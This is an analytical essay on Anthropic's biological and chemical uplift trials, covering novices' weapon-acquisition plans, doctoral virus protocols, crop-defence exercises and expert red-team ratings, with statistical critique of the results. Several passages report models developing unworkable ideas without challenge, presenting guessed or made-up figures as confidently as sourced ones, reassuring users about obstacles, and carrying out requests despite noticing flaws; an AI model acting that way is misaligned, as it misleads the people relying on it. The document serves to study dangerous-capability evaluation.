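In 2025, Anthropic had people it described as novices spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In a separate series of trials, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Claude improved their work too, although nobody wrote a complete protocol, even with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the series. The novices gained more points with Opus 4 than the biologists did, but the two groups had different tasks, and the model may have been better at the novices' task.

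### Novices planning how to acquire a weapon

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how safe it is. In the May 2025 card for Opus 4, Anthropic describes a controlled trial with eight to ten people in each group. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, including its research tools, but no advice on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the participants' written plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

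| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The gain with Opus 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but how unlikely depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic doesn't explain. With nine people per group, the gain of 38 points is about six standard errors if the figures are standard deviations, four if they are 95% confidence intervals, and two if they are standard errors. The gain with Sonnet 4 is between one and three standard errors. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released.

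Every participant had at least one critical failure, an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control group.

It is unclear how untrained these novices were, because the card gives no entry criteria. Anthropic hired them through Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that supply contractors for AI work. Elsewhere in the card, in a comparison of people's knowledge of biological weapons, "novices" are people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If the word means the same in the trial, the participants were graduates without training in biology, who may be better than most people at organising a long document.

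A good written plan also doesn't show that the writer could carry it out in a laboratory. Novices in the eight-week laboratory trial had access to Opus 4, among other models, and people with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people without it. Anthropic calls written trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

In 2024, Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. However, the procedures were easy, so the pilot is weak evidence about harder work, and a ceiling effect may have hidden any help from Claude.

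### How the trial affected the safeguards on Opus 4

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. It had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less in this trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result, 2.53, was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out a danger. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3), which include filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It released Sonnet 4 without these protections.

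Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards also drew on evidence beyond the trial. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and the model had improved on automated tests. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the release as the first real test of a policy under which the company had pledged to hold back certain models until it had adequate safety measures. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether the evaluations supported the decision, which Anthropic called "precautionary and provisional".

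Based on this trial, the caution was reasonable. Even if the ± figures are standard deviations, the most favourable reading, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. The true ratio could therefore be 2.8 or higher, even though the trial measured 2.53.

The trial could have failed to reassure Anthropic, but it could not have reached the upper limit, the level that the company had defined as clearly dangerous. The control group scored 25%, so the ratio would have been only 4 even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a difference in scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

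### Doctoral biologists writing a laboratory protocol

The virus trial tested a narrower, more specialised skill. Participants had doctorates in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence against them. They had to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make, though the method has been published. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which has 96 points and lists 18 possible critical failures.

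Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the most recent results and compares them with those of two earlier models. Each participant had 16 hours to work, spread over three or four days.

| | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
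| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 round had a control group of 11 people, and the later round had one of six. Anthropic shows their failures in a chart but doesn't state the averages in the text. It reports that biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

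Anthropic first reported the trial in the card for Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1, which Anthropic says was 1.97 times their control group's score. In an earlier round, biologists with Opus 4 scored 0.498, or 1.82 times their control group's score. Dividing each score by its ratio gives control group scores of about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 round and 0.27 in the Opus 4 round. The later control group may have scored higher because it had four days, while the earlier one had two.

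How much Claude's help grew between the two models again depends on the scale. The ratio rose only slightly, from 1.82 to 1.97, but the difference rose by about half, from about 22 points to 33.

### From fewer mistakes to a working protocol

A protocol with four critical failures won't work, and neither will a protocol with one. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely, that they occur independently, and that the average protocol has $m$ of them. The chance that a protocol has none is then

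$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{18}\right)^{18}$$

This comes to about 0.1% for the biologists with Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 failures, and about 0.7% for those with Mythos Preview, who averaged 4.3. The assumptions are crude, since some mistakes must be easier to make than others, but the calculation shows how a model can prevent nearly a quarter of the critical failures and still leave almost nobody with a working protocol. If the average fell to 1.8, the chance would be about 15%, and a group of 12 would have about a one-in-seven chance of producing no complete protocol.

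Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures in the trial would be an important sign of rising capability. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8. Mythos Preview's result two months later would have met the original standard but was far from meeting the new one. The change is defensible, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, and Anthropic announced it before publishing the Mythos Preview results. However, a standard that requires nearly flawless protocols is less useful for detecting gradual improvement.

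As in other paper exercises, participants had no chance to find and correct mistakes in the lab. But Anthropic notes that the procedure is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

### What the biologists added to the model

Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. All five of its protocols scored at least as well as the typical biologist's, and the best was at about the 83rd percentile, which suggests that about two of the 12 biologists beat all five.

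The comparison isn't exact, because the model had more tools when it worked alone and there were only five runs. But it gives no sign that a doctorate in biology improved the average result. On most tests, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues also did no better than the models they consulted, though one might have expected biologists to catch more of a model's mistakes.

One possible reason is that the task was outside most participants' specialties. A biologist who has never worked with this kind of virus may find a wrong step as plausible as a novice would. Another is that they had only 16 hours, and checking a long protocol line by line would have left less time to complete it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the mistakes in the biologists' protocols with those in the model's own. If they were mostly the same, the biologists had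 probably copied them; otherwise, the biologists were correcting some of the model's mistakes and adding others.

### Scenarios and new ideas

In a companion trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent with help from Mythos Preview, again in up to 16 hours. The task required judgement about which ideas could work, as well as knowledge of a published method. Outside experts graded each plan on how much the model had improved it and how likely it was to succeed. No plan did well on both, and even the best had technical gaps. The graders thought the results were similar to those for earlier models.

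They also noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes developed it in detail without challenging it. This could make a bad plan look better and waste its author's time. A specialist would probably spot the problem at the start, but someone who can't may take the detail as a sign that the idea is sound.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, so the trial is better evidence about the model's weaknesses than about how much the model helped.

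Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card describes an earlier trial of creative work that did have a control group. Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates wrote reports on new biological methods over three days, with or without Claude. Those with Claude scored about twice as high, but the graders judged no plan both original and likely to work. There was no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

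### Comparing the novices with the biologists

The two main series of trials almost allow a comparison between novices and experts. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with both groups, each group had about two days, and the control groups had similar scores.

| Opus 4 | Novices, acquisition plan | Doctoral biologists, virus protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 25% | about 27% |
| Score with AI | 63% | 50% |
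| Gain in percentage points | 38 | about 22 |
| Ratio | 2.53 | 1.82 |

The novices appear to have gained more than the biologists by either measure. Subtracting the novices' gain from the biologists' would give a differential uplift $D$ of about −16 points for Opus 4. The novices also appear to have gained more from an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which multiplied their score by 1.53 and the biologists' by 1.32.

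But that number has no clear meaning, because a point on one rubric isn't equivalent to a point on the other. The similar control scores show only that novices found their task about as difficult as biologists found theirs, not that the tasks were equally hard. A biologist who scored 27% on the virus protocol might have scored 55% on the acquisition plan without any AI. If Opus 4 had then raised that score to 65%, the biologist's gain would have been 10 points, compared with the novices' 38. But an expert might instead have used the model to improve an already good plan and reached 90%, a gain of 35 points.

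The difference may also come entirely from the model rather than the users. If everyone had copied the model's answers, the gap would show only that Opus 4 was better at one kind of document than the other. The biologists' results with Mythos Preview were very close to the model's results alone, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Later results are even harder to compare because the biologists used newer models (Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview) and had longer deadlines than the novices in early 2025. Any difference between their scores would combine the effects of a doctorate, extra time and up to a year of progress in AI.

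### Small groups and changing conditions

One comparison suggests that the virus trial's results are imprecise. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the newer model. The two models had nearly identical scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (48.3% and 47.7%), so Opus 4.6 was probably not much worse at virology. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less and was a different set of ten people.

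Chance could easily produce such a gap. If the number of failures has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is about 0.9. By the same method, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 (2.3 failures) is about 2.7 standard errors, but its lead over Opus 4.5 (1.3 failures) is only 1.5. Mythos Preview probably helped biologists more than its predecessors did, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

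The control group of six is a bigger problem, because one person with six more failures than usual would raise the group's average by one. Pooling it with the earlier control group of 11 would give a steadier baseline, but the earlier group had an extra day.

Anthropic also changed some of the results. The Opus 4.5 card lists a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for the biologists who used that model, while the Opus 4.6 card lists 0.61 and 5.6 for the same group. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to about 1.8. Neither change affects the main conclusion, but a revision of nearly 0.06 shows that the scores aren't precise enough for fine comparisons between models.

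### Relying on the developer's own reports

Anthropic chose the tasks, set the standards for concern and decided what to publish. In describing these trials, it doesn't say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. Blind grading is particularly important for written work like this.

A company that sells models has a reason to find little uplift, but Anthropic's 2025 trial contributed to a decision to restrict its own product further. Anthropic also used outside graders and reported results that came close to its limits. These are good signs, but they don't replace an outside check of the data.

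*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, makes a similar complaint. It agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion but objects that it depends on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also criticises the lack of any independent check on Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological risk.

### Later trials and other developers

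In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift as significant, but with three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the gap. Anthropic also calls these chemists "non-experts", apparently because they had no background in weapons. In most of the other trials, anyone with a doctorate in the field would count as an expert, so a reader who compares only the labels could mistake this for a result about novices.

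In its scenario trial for the same model, Anthropic replaced the individual biologists with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Again, Anthropic describes no control group for the biology teams.

Anthropic does not run such trials for every model. In May 2026 it assessed Claude Opus 4.8 with automated tests and relied on the earlier trials with Mythos Preview, because it judged the new model to be no more capable in this area. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports exercises with experts but no controlled trial of written plans. In that card, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capability, since the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them saves effort but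 leaves fewer chances to repeat a result from a group of ten.

When Opus 4 came out, other companies had published less work of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's acquisition trial and none by the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It evidently leaves out the trials that OpenAI and Meta ran in 2024. Gupta and colleagues have since published a controlled trial of written plans by novices.

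## Generalist scientists with AI against specialists with AI

In two 2026 exercises, Anthropic gave the same problem in plant biology to specialists in plant disease and to microbiologists from outside that field, and let both groups use its strongest model. The generalists did about as well as the specialists. This is some evidence that specialists don't keep a large lead once everyone has AI. But no team worked without AI, so the exercises didn't measure how large the specialists' lead was without it. Experts who tested the same models for dangerous uses mostly thought the models saved them time. Users who knew how to challenge the models caught more of the models' mistakes.

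### Two exercises in crop defence

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help create new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic tested for this with a defensive problem so that nobody had to design a weapon. Teams had to plan new ways to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease.

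Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to write their plans, which independent experts graded.

| | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist teams | 3 | 3 |
| Overall result | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility | Specialist teams scored marginally higher |
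| Other findings | Graders estimated 40 to 95 working days for the same work without AI | Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

The specialists in the June exercise included two world-leading experts on the disease and on resistance to it. Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might be close to the threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was still below the threshold, mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement.

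In September, the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, thinks generalists with AI largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge, but that specialists keep a modest advantage because they notice fine technical points and can direct the model to alternatives. For example, specialists saw that combining several sources of resistance involved a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned.

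These exercises have an advantage over most of the other trials because people at both skill levels had access to the model and did the same task. In Anthropic's trials with Opus 4, the novices and the doctoral biologists did different tasks.

### What a ranking of five or six teams can show

If specialist training made no difference and the six teams in the June exercise finished in random order, there would be 20 equally likely ways to arrange three generalist and three specialist teams. Generalists take the top two places in four of these, so they would do at least this well by chance 20% of the time:

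$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{4}{20}$$

Specialists taking the top two places would have been just as notable, and counting that result too doubles the probability to 40%. The generalists led on both quality and feasibility, but leading on the second measure adds little evidence, because a grader who likes a plan will probably score it higher on both. Even if all three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 5%, or 10% counting the reverse result as well.

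The June result is therefore almost no evidence that generalists do better than specialists. It is stronger evidence against a big specialist lead. If specialist teams with AI scored one standard deviation higher on average, a typical specialist team would beat about 84% of generalist teams. Assuming scores follow a normal distribution, generalists would then take the top two places only about 3% of the time. The June result is six to seven times as likely if the two groups are equal as it is if specialists have a lead of that size.

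The September result is less informative. If specialists had the same one-standard-deviation lead, at least one of the three generalist teams would still beat a specialist team about 64% of the time, compared with 90% if the groups were equal. Anthropic didn't publish the teams' scores, so the size of the specialists' marginal lead is unclear. The results of the two exercises fit a small difference between generalists and specialists better than a large one.

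### Why equal scores don't measure uplift

A small difference with AI would mean that generalists gained more, provided that they would have been well behind without it. We can see this by rearranging the formula for differential uplift, with specialists as the experts and generalists as the less skilled group:

$$D = (T_{\text{spec}} - T_{\text{gen}}) - (C_{\text{spec}} - C_{\text{gen}})$$

The exercises provide evidence only about the first bracket, the gap with AI. Measuring the second bracket, the gap without AI, would require teams of both kinds working with only the internet. If both groups score 70 with AI, but without it specialists would have scored 50 and generalists 30, then the generalists gained 40 points and the specialists 20. If both would have scored 30 without AI, both gained 40 points and the model didn't close any gap.

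Without AI, specialists in plant disease might have done only slightly better than other microbiologists on a plant disease problem with a 16-hour limit. In the September exercise, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. If they were right, most teams without AI would have scored close to zero, and the specialists would have had little chance to show what they knew. Given three months, the specialists might have done much better than the others. The size of the gap that AI closed therefore depends on the deadline as well as on the participants' expertise.

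The graders' estimate in June that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5, doesn't settle this either. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the average implies that AI made the teams about 36 times as fast, or 18 times if the graders were imagining one person doing the work of two. The graders had seen only the finished plans, and nobody timed a team without AI, which would probably have written something shorter. Anthropic also gives one estimate for all the teams, so the published figures don't show whether generalists saved more time than specialists. They might have saved much more, for example if a specialist would have needed 40 days for a plan that would have taken a generalist 95.

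### What the AI experts and the model contributed

Every team included someone who was very good at using language models. This makes the comparison fairer, since otherwise a generalist who was good with AI could have beaten a specialist who had hardly used it. But it also means the results apply to pairs rather than individuals. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes considerable expertise in both science and language models, and that performance drops quickly when users steer the model badly. A microbiologist working alone with Mythos 5 might have done considerably worse than these teams.

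Another possibility is that the model wrote most of every plan. Both experts and generalists who worked with Mythos 5.1 said it tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. In Anthropic's June trial of harmful scenarios, all five three-person teams also settled on the same general type of agent. If the model wrote most of the crop plans, graders would have had trouble telling the teams apart even if the generalists had learned nothing about plant disease.

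Testing the AI expert without a biologist, and the model alone, would help to separate these explanations. In the trial where doctoral biologists wrote a virus protocol, those using Mythos Preview did no better on average than the model alone, so it isn't safe to assume that either kind of biologist added much.

The task may also have favoured generalists. The disease was imaginary and the teams had to find new approaches, so knowing the established methods probably helped less than it would in ordinary work. The teams produced written plans, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs would work. A specialist's experience of what goes wrong in practice might matter more in greenhouse work than in writing a plan. The task was also defensive, and generalists who can match specialists at protecting a crop could not necessarily match them at making a weapon,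 which requires different knowledge and presents different practical obstacles.

### How experts rated the models' help

For each of its Mythos models, Anthropic also asked specialists in fields such as virology, biosecurity and chemical defence to develop a dangerous scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 1 means it was comparable to a junior specialist, and 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 means it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered rare insights that few experts could provide.

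| Model | Biology experts | Chemistry experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Median 2; two experts gave it 3 and none gave it 4 | No separate ratings, but comments similar to the biologists' |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | No median published; two experts put it at or above the level of a knowledgeable specialist | At or near the level of a specialist, occasionally higher |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Median 2 | Two put it at the level of a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 |

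The biology ratings hardly changed between April and September. Biologists who had tested both of the later models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower. All three models scored between 56% and 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the experts may have been right that the models were about equally useful in this field.

As in most expert red teaming, no one measured what the same experts could have done without the model. The ratings also depend heavily on the rater. The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 may have asked harder questions than the other two, been less skilled at prompting or had higher standards, and three raters are too few to tell which.

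Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with only basic technical training produce known weapons. The inference is indirect because experts give the ratings. Anthropic reasons that a model can't help such people significantly unless it can give the kind of guidance a typical expert could. On that reasoning, a rating of 2 is at most a necessary condition, since someone with basic training might not be able to use advice that saves an expert a week.

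### Whether help increases with expertise

After its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's performance matched the user's own scientific expertise. People got more out of it if they knew more and were better at prompting. But Anthropic also reported that "non-experts" with the model did significantly better than a control group. These non-experts were the seven doctoral chemists from its June trial, who had no apparent background in weapons.

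Both findings can be true, because the first is about how good the results were with AI ($T$) and the second is about how much AI improved them ($T - C$). Experts with AI may produce better work than non-experts with AI simply because they would also have produced better work without it. Anthropic had no control group of weapons experts, so the chemistry results can't show which group gained more.

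The experts rated the help more highly, at or near the level of a specialist, while ratings from the exercise with non-experts clustered around "moderate". That suggests that experts gained more, but the two groups may have understood "moderate" differently. Experts are also better placed to recognise specialist advice.

With only three chemists in the control group, the non-experts' gain would need to be very consistent to be statistically significant. In a test based on how the ten chemists ranked, all three controls would have to come last or very nearly last. Only four of the 120 possible sets of places for the three are low enough to pass the usual 5% threshold, even in a one-sided test. Anthropic doesn't give the individual scores or say which test it used.

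The tests of Mythos Preview have the same ambiguity. Working with the model, expert red teamers consistently constructed scenarios that they judged largely feasible. All ten doctoral biologists who attempted the same kind of task produced plans with critical shortcomings. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model is a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But Anthropic also says that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model, so they might have been just as far ahead without it. The experts also rated their own scenarios, whereas outside graders assessed the biologists' plans.

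### Who catches the model's mistakes

Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently judged that it helps most where the user knows least. This is consistent with help increasing with expertise, because the experts were comparing the model's help inside and outside their own fields, and they were trained scientists in both cases. A virologist asking about chemistry can still judge whether an argument makes sense and knows what sort of evidence to ask for. The generalists in the crop exercises were in much the same position. We can learn little from either group about how much AI helps people with no scientific training.

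One expert Anthropic consulted warned that the impression might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at recognising mistakes outside their own field. A model that made equally many mistakes in every field would seem most reliable in the fields its user knew least about. This is a serious problem for any study that asks users how much a model has helped, but less of a problem for the crop exercises, where independent experts graded the generalists' plans and could look for mistakes the generalists had missed.

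Anthropic's red teamers found many mistakes in the later models too. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The mistakes included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and exaggerated claims about what a design could do.

How much training someone needs to catch a mistake depends on the mistake. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, and a careful person with a calculator can find many arithmetic errors. Guesses are harder to catch. People who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry found that its answers presented sourced, estimated and made-up figures with equal confidence, and that they could tell them apart only by recalculating them. Someone without training in chemistry would often be unable to do that.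 The trade-off that the plant specialists noticed was even harder to catch, because the problem was something the model's answer left out.

Anthropic expects that better prompting and software can probably reduce two of the more common faults, inventing references and losing track of earlier constraints in long sessions. The AI experts in the crop exercises may have helped in this way, leaving the generalists with fewer mistakes to handle. If so, the specialists' remaining advantage would come mostly from handling subtler errors better, which fits Frontier Design Group's explanation.

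Whether users challenge a model may also depend partly on habit. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and reassure users about practical obstacles, but it readily revised the plans when someone objected. A sceptical non-specialist could therefore get some corrections just by asking what might go wrong, but would still have to judge whether the revised plan was any better. How well this works also depends on the model. Red teamers found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, and that it often noticed flaws in a request but carried it out anyway.

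Knowledge also matters when users write their questions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the red-teaming task to some of its own science and engineering fellows, with instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed a lot to their designs and pushed back on weak ideas, which Mythos Preview had often failed to do. But the fellows found they had to use their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements, while the experts rated most of their own scenarios as largely feasible.

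All this evidence about mistakes comes from users' and reviewers' comments. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors each kind of user saw, caught or missed, so it is impossible to say how much more reliable specialists were.

### Later models

Anthropic used only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, which it released between the two Mythos models. It ran no crop-defence exercise or uplift trials and used no red teamers, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 in this area. Anthropic repeated its view that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers with substantial experience of language models.

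Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that automated tests can miss differences between models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar scores on the biology tests but performed very differently when each had to plan a 24-hour protein-design project without human help. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 required designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first attempt and none in its second, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a difference like that would matter a great deal to a team with 16 hours to finish a plan.

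By November 2026 Anthropic had also released a stronger model to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a protein-design test score of 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Generalists might get closer to specialists with the newer model if it makes fewer of the subtle mistakes that only specialists notice, but the higher score doesn't show whether it does.

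## Do novices gain facts and experts gain planning help?

Chan and colleagues expect AI to give novices easier access to information, and to give experts mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. No one has properly tested this idea, because no published trial has scored facts and planning separately in both novices and experts. The evidence for experts is thin. For novices it is mixed, since they also did much better on written troubleshooting questions when they had AI. The evidence somewhat better fits the explanation that the gain depends on how often the AI is right and how often the user notices when it is wrong.

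| Trial | Participants, and who had AI | Task | AI models | Gain with AI | Evidence on the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Biologists and students; half of each | Written threat tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | Accuracy out of 10: biologists +0.88, students +0.25 | Cannot test it |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o trial | Experts and novices; some of each | Written biology questions | GPT-4o (2024) | Published only as a chart | Cannot test it |
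| Wan and colleagues | Novices and security professionals; everyone, in the second hour | Hacking | Llama 3 405B (2024) | Phases completed: novices +22%, experts −6% | Weakly against, for experts |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical participants; a random half | Hacking | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others (2025) | Easiest attack completed: novices +18 points, technical +5 | Cannot test it |
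| Basque and colleagues | Novices and experts; everyone, on one of two programs | Reverse engineering | Trial published in 2026 | Comprehension rate: novices +98%, experts little | For novices, weakly in favour; for experts, weakly against |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, with and without AI; experts without it | Biology questions on a computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others (2025) | Virology Capabilities Test: from 5.1% to 27.7% | Mixed, for novices |
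| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Novices; half | Three-day laboratory procedure | o1 (2024) | Finished: 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without | Cannot test it |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices; half | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Models from mid-2025 | Finished: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Weakly in favour, for novices |
| Anthropic, acquisition plan | Novices; all but a control group | Written plan | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | From 25% to 63% | Weakly against, for novices |
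| Anthropic, virus protocol | Doctoral biologists; all but a control group | Written protocol | Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview (2025–26) | With Opus 4: from about 27% to 50% | Cannot test it |
| Anthropic, crop defence | Specialists and generalists; everyone | Written plan | Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 (2026) | Not measured | Cannot test it |

### What the idea predicts

Suppose a trial gave every participant one score for facts and another for planning and troubleshooting. If the idea is right, novices should gain more on facts than on planning, and experts should gain more on planning than on facts:

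$$U_{\text{novice, facts}} > U_{\text{novice, planning}} \qquad U_{\text{expert, planning}} > U_{\text{expert, facts}}$$

The prediction about experts could come true merely because of a ceiling effect, since experts already know most of the facts in an ordinary test. A fair test would need to include facts that many experts don't know.

A more cautious version of the idea says only that the balance tips further towards planning for experts than for novices:

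$$(U_{\text{expert, planning}} - U_{\text{expert, facts}}) - (U_{\text{novice, planning}} - U_{\text{novice, facts}}) > 0$$

Testing this involves eight averages but only four groups of people, because each person can supply two scores. If both scores have standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $r$ within each group, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With a correlation of 0.5, this equals $s$, and the trial needs about as many people as one that measures differential uplift on a single score. That can still mean several hundred people, as the calculations for OpenAI's 2024 trial showed.

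### What the trials suggest about novices

The best evidence against the idea is that AI raised novices' scores more than fivefold on troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. In Anthropic's trial, novices with Claude Opus 4 also wrote much better plans, although a plan's score inevitably depends partly on facts.

Other results point the other way. Zhang and colleagues found no gain from AI on the long virology design problem, perhaps because everyone already had the key scientific paper and didn't need AI to find it. In the laboratory trial, AI did not improve novices' success at assembling DNA, which takes a lot of planning, but that may be because the 2025 models gave wrong advice.

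The participants' own accounts are inconclusive. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 93.5% of the novices with AI mentioned using it for research and 80.5% for direct answers to the main questions. Yet the written responses showed no clear difference between participants with and without AI in how often they did research or explained things independently. Lists of sources were 16 percentage points more common in responses written with AI.

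Direct answers to novices are also hard to classify as facts or planning help. A novice who pastes in a troubleshooting question and copies the reply has received help with troubleshooting without doing any. If the fault is common, the model may only be repeating a fix that appeared many times in its training data, so the same answer could be classed as troubleshooting, based on the user's problem, or as recall, based on what the model contributed. The distinction between facts and planning works better for describing what a person knows than what a model provides.

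LAB-Bench, another test set the novices worked on, comes close to separating the two because it has sections on recalling scientific literature and on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But the novices answered only 28 of its questions, spread over several kinds of task, and no experts had access to AI.

### What the trials suggest about experts

Doctoral biologists wrote better protocols with Claude, which is consistent with help in planning. But a missing fact can cause a critical failure just as a planning mistake can, and Anthropic doesn't report separate scores for the two. The opinions of the six biologists who spent a week with o1-preview fit the idea better, since more of them valued the model for speed than for information they would not have found online.

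The hacking trials fit this pattern less well. Attacking a computer involves a lot of planning and troubleshooting, yet security professionals gained nothing measurable from Llama 3 405B. In the trial by Basque and colleagues, AI was best at recognising standard algorithms, which is close to recall. Experts sometimes did worse with AI when looking for vulnerabilities, which is closer to problem-solving.

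A simple explanation for these findings is that people get help with whatever the model is good at. Earlier models could supply many facts but were bad at planning, so they gave little help to people who already knew those facts. Later models are better at planning. The popular view may therefore reflect the models of a particular period as much as the differences between novices and experts.

### Substitution and multiplication

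If AI substitutes for skill, its users all perform near the level of the model alone, and novices gain most because they start lowest. Several results fit this pattern. Novices with AI matched the experts' rate in reverse engineering, graders could hardly tell generalists from specialists in the crop exercises, and biologists with Mythos Preview did about as well as the model alone. But people don't always make full use of a model. The novices who scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test had access to a model that scored 43.8% by itself.

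If AI instead multiplies skill, experts gain the most. A factor of 1.5 would raise a novice's score from 20 points to 30 and an expert's from 40 to 60, widening the gap between them. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Hack The Box's figures on team speed fit this pattern, but neither compares skill groups fairly. Simple multiplication would also raise everyone's score by the same ratio. In Anthropic's trials with Opus 4, the ratio was higher for novices than for biologists, although the two groups had different tasks.

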